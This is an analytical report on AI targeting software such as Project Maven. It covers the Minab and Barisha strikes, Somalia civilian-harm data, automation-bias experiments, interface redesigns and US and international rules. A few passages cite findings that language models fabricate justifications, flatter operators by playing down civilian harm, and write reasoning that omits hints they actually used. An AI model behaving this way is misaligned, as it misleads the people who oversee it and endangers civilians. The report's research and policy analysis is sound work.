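Members of Congress asked about the software early on. Forty-six Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March, and more than 120 House Democrats followed on 12 March, asking whether Maven had been used to identify the school and whether a person had verified the target. In July, Democratic senators demanded that the Pentagon release the probe's findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according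 to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

Officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The House version of the annual defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate draft contains similar language. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the elections, so over-reliance on Maven has been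 reported but not established as a contributing cause at Minab.

### The vehicle at Barisha

The Minab site was an old entry in a database, whereas the software reportedly detected a new target in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. About 300 metres away, two farm workers, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a friend named Barakat home from an olive press. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the two farm workers, and Barakat lost his right arm.

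The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so nobody could have raised it when NPR first interviewed Barakat. The case therefore rests on combining Manson's account of the detection with Barakat's account of the strike.

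If the two accounts describe the same vehicle, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. The helicopters might never have attacked it without the software, so the detection may have been a cause of the deaths even though it was accurate. The error came afterwards, when somebody judged that the men inside were a lawful target. A box around a moving vehicle near a raid does not show who is in it, but it can make the vehicle seem suspicious by drawing attention to it.

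The same ability helped in the shepherd's case, when Maven found him faster than an analyst did. Whether a quick detection protects or endangers a civilian depends on what the crew are looking for. At Barisha they were looking for threats to the raid. The unreleased review might show how long the commander had to decide, what he saw besides the detection and whether anyone suggested that the men were passers-by.

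### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether strikes became more or less harmful overall once forces had the software. Airwars, a charity that records civilian harm, and The Intercept investigated this question for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept published. According to Manson, Maven arrived at a base in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side.

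| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase reflects a rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

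The increase per strike is also uncertain. The rates of 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap this large between groups of these sizes would still occur by chance about one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, but it has an obvious explanation other than software.

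In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser, and the administration let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, with or without AI. The military also used private contractors more.

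The comparison is harder still because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Published counts of declared US strikes rose from roughly 14 in 2016 to 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, which suggests that the escalation started before Maven arrived. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 in Trump's first four. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, a separate study of 884 air operations in four countries also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm they may accept.

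None of this rules out Maven as a cause of harm. A tool that finds more targets will probably lead to more strikes if the rules allow them, so the software and the looser rules may have reinforced each other. Manson reports that early versions had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, though the first models had trained on Somali footage and may have done better in Somalia. Maven may equally have reduced the harm. If the looser rules alone would have pushed deaths per strike to 0.7, 0.52 would be an improvement.

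Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and draws the more cautious conclusion that no evidence supports advocates' claims that the AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that the AI increased harm either. They also concern the early detection software, not the interface staff now use to prepare and approve targets.

### Records that would allow causal findings

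Fogarty could establish what happened on the Vincennes because the ship's Aegis system had recorded its data, and he could compare the tapes with what the crew remembered. Investigators of newer systems would need more than that, because software now also ranks, summarises and recommends.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The screen as each person saw it, with times | Whether Maven displayed a date for the Minab site |
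| What each person opened, changed or rejected | Whether staff looked at the images or only at the entry |
| The version and settings of the software | Whether a launcher was in automatic mode, or which threshold produced a label |
| Which strikes used the software, and at what stage | Whether those strikes in Somalia harmed more civilians than the rest |
| Targets that reviewers removed | How many errors the procedure caught, with and without the software |
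| Civilian harm, counted in the same way for every strike | Whether any difference in harm is real or comes from better reporting |

Targets removed before a strike are easy to overlook because they never become incidents. If Maven's new checks disqualify twenty targets that staff had approved, that is as important for evaluating the software as one school that staff failed to identify.

With such records, an army could replay a case to reviewers who don't know how it ended, showing half of them the original display and half a changed one. If reviewers who saw "use last confirmed 2012" asked for a new image far more often than the others, that would be good evidence that the missing date mattered at Minab. The US Navy did something similar after 1988 in its research programme on decision-making under stress, testing crews on simulated air threats with redesigned displays.

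Replays show how a display affects a judgement, but not how it affects the number of civilians killed. To measure that, an army could compare units that received the software at different times while operating under the same rules. Suppose one unit in Somalia had received Maven in December 2017 and another a year later. If civilian deaths per strike had risen equally in both during 2018, the rules would be the better explanation. If they had risen only in the first, there would be reason to suspect the software.

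The comparison would need about 600 strikes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 20 per cent in the share that harm civilians. That is several times as many as Somalia provided. The war in Iran, with 13,000 targets in 38 days, had more than enough, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It released its files on the 2021 Kabul strike only after a newspaper sued.

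## Interface features, training and rules meant to improve reliance

Armed forces can change what their screens show and how they train people to use them without waiting for such records. Researchers have tested many possible changes, mostly on small groups of students, pilots or doctors. A change is worth making if people then follow more of the system's good advice and less of its bad advice, so it is not enough to make staff more suspicious of everything on the screen.

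### Showing how reliable the system is

Some of the oldest relevant experiments concern combat identification aids, devices that help a soldier decide whether to shoot. The soldier's rifle sends out a signal, and if a friendly soldier's equipment returns one, the aid shows "friend". If no signal comes back, it shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose equipment has a flat battery.

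In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had 24 people use a simulated aid at different levels of reliability. The half who were told the level adjusted their reliance more appropriately than the half who were not. In 2011 Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that people did better when the display combined the reliability information with the identification than when it showed the two separately. Showing an error rate beside the identification will therefore probably help more than putting it in a training manual.

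The figure has to come from tests, not from the system's own confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people an imperfect target-detection aid and found that they were more willing to comply with it when it appeared as a highly confident expert. Such compliance is dangerous with software like the experimental Air Force system that was 90 per cent confident but right about 25 per cent of the time.

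Wording can also signal uncertainty in drafted text. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. A target summary could use such a phrase in its weakest sentence, though staff would soon ignore it if it appeared in every paragraph.

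The main difficulty is that the army has to measure how often the system is right in conditions like the present ones, and often it cannot. An accurate display would then read "not tested in this terrain", but few suppliers will volunteer to show that.

### Showing status instead of a recommendation

A status display describes the situation ("two calls mention the tyres") and leaves the user to decide what to do, while a recommendation proposes an action ("strike the workshop").

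In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared displays that gave information with displays that recommended actions, using 27 pilots in a flight simulator whose aircraft were icing up. Both kinds of display helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and their performance suffered most with the display that told them what to do. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman got a similar result in 2007 with 18 people in a simulated targeting task that involved matching friendly units to enemy targets, much as Maven does. Wrong recommendations hurt their decisions more than wrong information did, and the harm was greater when the system was usually right.

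These studies are small, but their results agree, and one used a task close to the real one. A status display is slower to use than a good recommendation. It can also steer the user through the facts it includes. A screen that shows the vans from the launching area but leaves out the ordinary customers in effect makes a recommendation.

A sensible compromise would be for the interface to show only status information for anything that makes a person or building a target, and to recommend actions only in warnings, such as "possible clinic, check before striking".

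### Recording a judgement before seeing the system's

If an analyst has to record how she would classify a workshop before the AI's label appears, the label cannot anchor her first opinion. An experiment involving fictional sick aliens suggested that this order matters most under time pressure.

A 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to answering before seeing the AI's advice. Among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, those who first recorded a provisional finding agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They did not take any longer. Writing down an answer seems to commit people to it, which may partly explain why the West Point cadets, who also answered first, rejected so many useful corrections.

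Whether analysts should make their own judgement before seeing the software's output depends on what the software is for. If it proposes a target, getting an independent judgement first is worth losing some good advice. A warning about civilians should appear at once, before anyone has decided that the building is empty. Judging first is also impractical for large amounts of data. An analyst can assess one workshop herself, but she cannot first watch a week of video from forty drones, and the software is there to search that video.

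### Explanations

An explanation shows why the system produced an output, for example by highlighting part of an image or listing the facts that raised a score. Lawyers and legislators favor explanations because a person who understands a recommendation should be able to reject a bad one.

Experiments outside the military give only limited support for the idea that these measures improve reliance on AI. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and the AI more accurate as a team.

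In a 2025 review of 35 studies of automation bias, Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti similarly concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions. Very technical explanations and very simple ones can both strengthen misplaced trust, especially in less experienced people who know little about AI. The Israeli experiment, in which explanations also raised acceptance, fits this pattern.

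Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much quicker than solving the maze. For the workshop, a useful explanation would play the two calls starting at the relevant moment, whereas a chart showing that "phone contacts" contributed 40 per cent of the score would give the analyst nothing to check.

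Explanations written by language models need particular care. In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a second CSET study, Probasco, Toner and colleagues warn that such models can fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a model may give operators the answers they want, for instance by playing down expected civilian harm.

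One proposal is for systems to keep the model's reasoning in readable form. Investigators would welcome this record, but it may not reflect what produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often. A link to the original call is still safer than a model's account of why the call matters, although some readers will lack the clearance to open the link.

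### Dates, dissent and ranges

The Minab case is the main argument for an interface that shows when someone last confirmed a building's use and which databases the software has not searched. Nobody appears to have tested such a display on targeting staff.

Showing the date of the intelligence on screen may also not be enough. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), reporting from that summer indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the school strike. This is hard to reconcile with officials' statements to Bloomberg that staff had relied on the software to raise such warnings, although the two accounts could both be true of different people. If commanders did bypass a warning, a displayed date would not have stopped them. The system would have had to keep the site off the strike list until somebody confirmed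 what it was used for. Such a hold also delays attacks on real bases, so it makes most sense for buildings that civilians could plausibly be using.

Summaries can easily omit dissent. In the workshop case, the commander might never see the agency's remark that the owner also repaired ordinary cars unless the screen reserves a place for it. Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility can also reduce bias. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. Telling the students to be fair made no difference, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced their bias. A reviewer could similarly ask what the drone video would have shown if the workshop did nothing but repair vans.

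Displaying a second opinion may achieve little on its own. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, people screening X-ray images received advice simultaneously from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and made too little use of both. It is also unclear whether staff would side with the person or the automated aid if the two disagreed. Pearson (2016) mentions an experiment in which 40 people relied more on automation when the risk was higher, the reverse of the Israeli result, but points out flaws in its design. Requiring someone to answer the dissenting opinion in writing would therefore be safer, and takes a few minutes per target.

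The obvious change to estimates of civilian deaths is to show the spread of possible outcomes instead of a single figure. Gardony and colleagues recommend frequencies such as "1 out of 10" over percentages, especially for people who are less comfortable with numbers. They also describe animations that show one possible outcome per frame and convey a distribution better than error bars do. For the hall next to the workshop, seven of ten frames would show it empty, two would show a family of five inside, and one would show thirty people.

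People can make good use of such forecasts. In a 2012 study by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, volunteers decided whether to salt roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of frost decided better, and trusted the forecast more, than those who saw only a predicted temperature. Nobody has shown the same for proportionality judgements, and a commander who wants to strike might read "0 to 30 deaths" as nearly zero. Thirty deaths would be harder to overlook if they appeared in one frame out of ten. However the forecast is displayed, staff need some basis for the probabilities.

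### Pauses and second reviewers

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice on replacing ingredients in a meal. Some of the 199 participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants disliked them, which may be why few products include them.

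A pause takes little of the reviewers' time. Thirty seconds for each of 1,000 targets adds up to 8 hours and 20 minutes, and ten reviewers on duty around the clock have 240 hours a day between them. But a pause helps only if the reviewer has something to look at and the authority to act on it. When an enemy crew is about to fire rockets, the commander should be able to skip the pause, and the system should record that she did.

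Adding a second reviewer takes much more staff time and may add little. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with individuals in a simulated flying task. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow it when other instruments contradicted it. This supports giving the second reviewer different material to start from and withholding the first reviewer's decision.

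Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further and want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. With four stages, the ten reviewers would have 3.6 minutes per target at each stage. Unless the army also hires more people or strikes less, this rule could add reviews but make each one less careful. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, worries that a person placed at the end of the process is there for appearance, because the choices that mattered came earlier, when others prepared the data.

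More human involvement can do harm. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier because the computer handles the take-off more safely. The comparison works for tasks such as copying coordinates, but not for proportionality judgements, which the law expects a person to make and which no test has shown that software makes better.

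### Training with known errors

In Skitka's experiment, training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is discouraging for targeting, because missing a clinic that the interface has not marked is an error of omission.

Letting people experience an aid's failures may do more to improve reliance. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

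Airports use this idea daily by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. A targeting staff could do something similar with decoy files. If the software mixed 20 decoys into a day's 1,000 candidates, reviewing them at 14.4 minutes each would take less than five hours in total. If the reviewers caught 16, the army would have a first, rough estimate of the share of wrong targets they detect, which nobody outside the army seems to know at present. The true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. A decoy could end up on the live target list, so the system would have to remove every one before the commander sees the list, or staff would have to run the exercise on a separate network.

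Probasco and colleagues propose exams for operators involved in lethal operations, regular recertification of their units, and an officer in each unit who records mistakes. Navies and air forces already do this for ships and aircraft. These measures take staff time, and their benefit depends on whether the exams include cases in which the software is wrong.

### Testing people and software together

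In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. A targeting test should therefore compare staff alone, software alone, and staff using the software.

Tests should also use military participants, because *Leading the Convoy* reports that military and civilian participants experienced the same simulation differently and made different decisions. Tests can also be realistic. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police wearing darkened goggles fired live rounds with the help of an identification aid that was either always right or right 60 per cent of the time.

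Limited money and access hinder testing and monitoring. The Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons, and questions whether the department can get enough data from companies' proprietary systems to monitor them.

### One target screen before and after

The table applies these changes to an invented screen for the tyre workshop.

| Element | Before | After | Support for the change |
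|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Label lies over the image from the start | Label appears once the analyst has noted her own view | Experiments, which also found more resistance to good advice |
| Label | "Rocket store" | "Two calls mention 'the tyres'. Nobody has seen inside." | Small simulations, one of them of targeting |
| Reliability | "Confidence 91%" | "Right in 13 of 20 checked cases in towns like this" | Small experiments on combat identification |
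| Age | "Updated today" | "Use last confirmed 19 days ago" | Reasoning, and the reports on Minab |
| Dissent | Nothing | "Agency: owner also repairs ordinary cars", with a box for a reply | Mostly reasoning |
| Civilian deaths | "4" | "Of 10 such nights: hall empty on 7, five people on 2, thirty on 1" | Experiments on weather and other forecasts |
| Time | "6:00" | "This aircraft leaves in 6 minutes. The next arrives in 50." | Reasoning |
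| Buttons | One click to approve, five to question | One click each to approve, reject, wait, change weapon or look again | Studies of defaults in other fields |

No experiment has tested all of this together, and a screen showing so much could cause reviewers to miss the one line that matters. If the new version took four minutes longer per target, an army with 1,000 targets a day would need about three more reviewers on duty at all times, which would cost little compared with 1,000 bombs.

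### What US rules require

For targeting software, no US rule in force in November 2026 appears to require any of the changes in the table. The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires their interfaces to be understandable to trained operators and to give clear feedback on the system's status.

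According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. This is broadly right, but the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out and prioritise targets for an operator, so the directive may cover targeting software built into a weapon. It usually would not cover a system on a headquarters computer, such as Maven.

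The House version of the annual defence policy bill would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change". The Senate version also covers AI used in targeting and, according to Just Security, would require tests in realistic conditions, training in how to question and override the system, and a register of failures.

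Neither version appears to specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. Individual senators' bills went further on testing. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and machines work together. Elissa Slotkin's would allow certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate were no higher than a trained operator's. Negotiations on the defence bill continued in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

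The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that Congress has so far not legislated on the reliability of AI models, although the previous year's defence act created a team to develop a framework for assessing them.

The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which a 2021 memo set out as six tenets. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported that 29 of the 64 actions meant to put them into practice were unfinished. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

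The watchdog also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of these projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300, so it suggests a problem but does not show how common it is.

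US policy on civilian harm was meant to place specialists in targeting teams, where they would ask about civilian buildings near a target. The Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024, according to research cited by Just Security. The policy formally remains in place, but ProPublica's *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth "Defunded and Impeded" Efforts* reports that, according to staff, cuts have since removed about 90 per cent of the programme.

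The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the senior steering committee had stopped meeting and that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Crow, Warren and other Democratic lawmakers (2026) quote the finding that the department no longer has the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its legal duties. The administration has wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center, but Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Congress would first have to repeal the law requiring the center.

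### International rules and positions

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Whether a decision-support system counts as a means or method of warfare is unsettled. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat it as one.

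There is a good case for reviewing decision-support software when it influences who becomes a target. But a review that tested only the model would miss most of what matters, because the same classifier can be fairly safe with one interface and dangerous with another. Reviewers would also have to decide whether replacing the language model or lowering a threshold requires a new review.

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (November 2023) calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and leaves the content of the training to each state.

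The most advanced United Nations talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons. Their draft text refers to automation bias, as Kahn points out, but a treaty based on that text might not cover software that only advises. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a broader, non-binding resolution on AI in the military domain. Blanchard and Bruun see three options for governments: bring decision support into the talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these. Adding decision support to the existing talks would be quickest to arrange, but could slow negotiations that are already difficult.

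The campaign group Article 36 wants states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at a review conference in late 2026, and also to give specific attention to AI-led targeting. The ICRC has long held that people must make the legal judgements that humanitarian law requires, and that software may inform those judgements but not replace them. It repeated its concerns about decision support in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025. None of the interfaces in this field would openly violate that position, since each leaves a person to approve the strike. However, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the approval button alone does not demonstrate control.

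### Questions the Pentagon has not answered

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about the use of AI for targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The Pentagon does not appear to have replied publicly.

In a March letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), more than 120 House Democrats had already asked what role AI played in "making legal determinations" in Iran, and at what point a person reviewed its output. When ProPublica asked about the July letter on civilian harm, which contained 20 questions, a spokesperson said only that the department would respond directly to those who wrote it.
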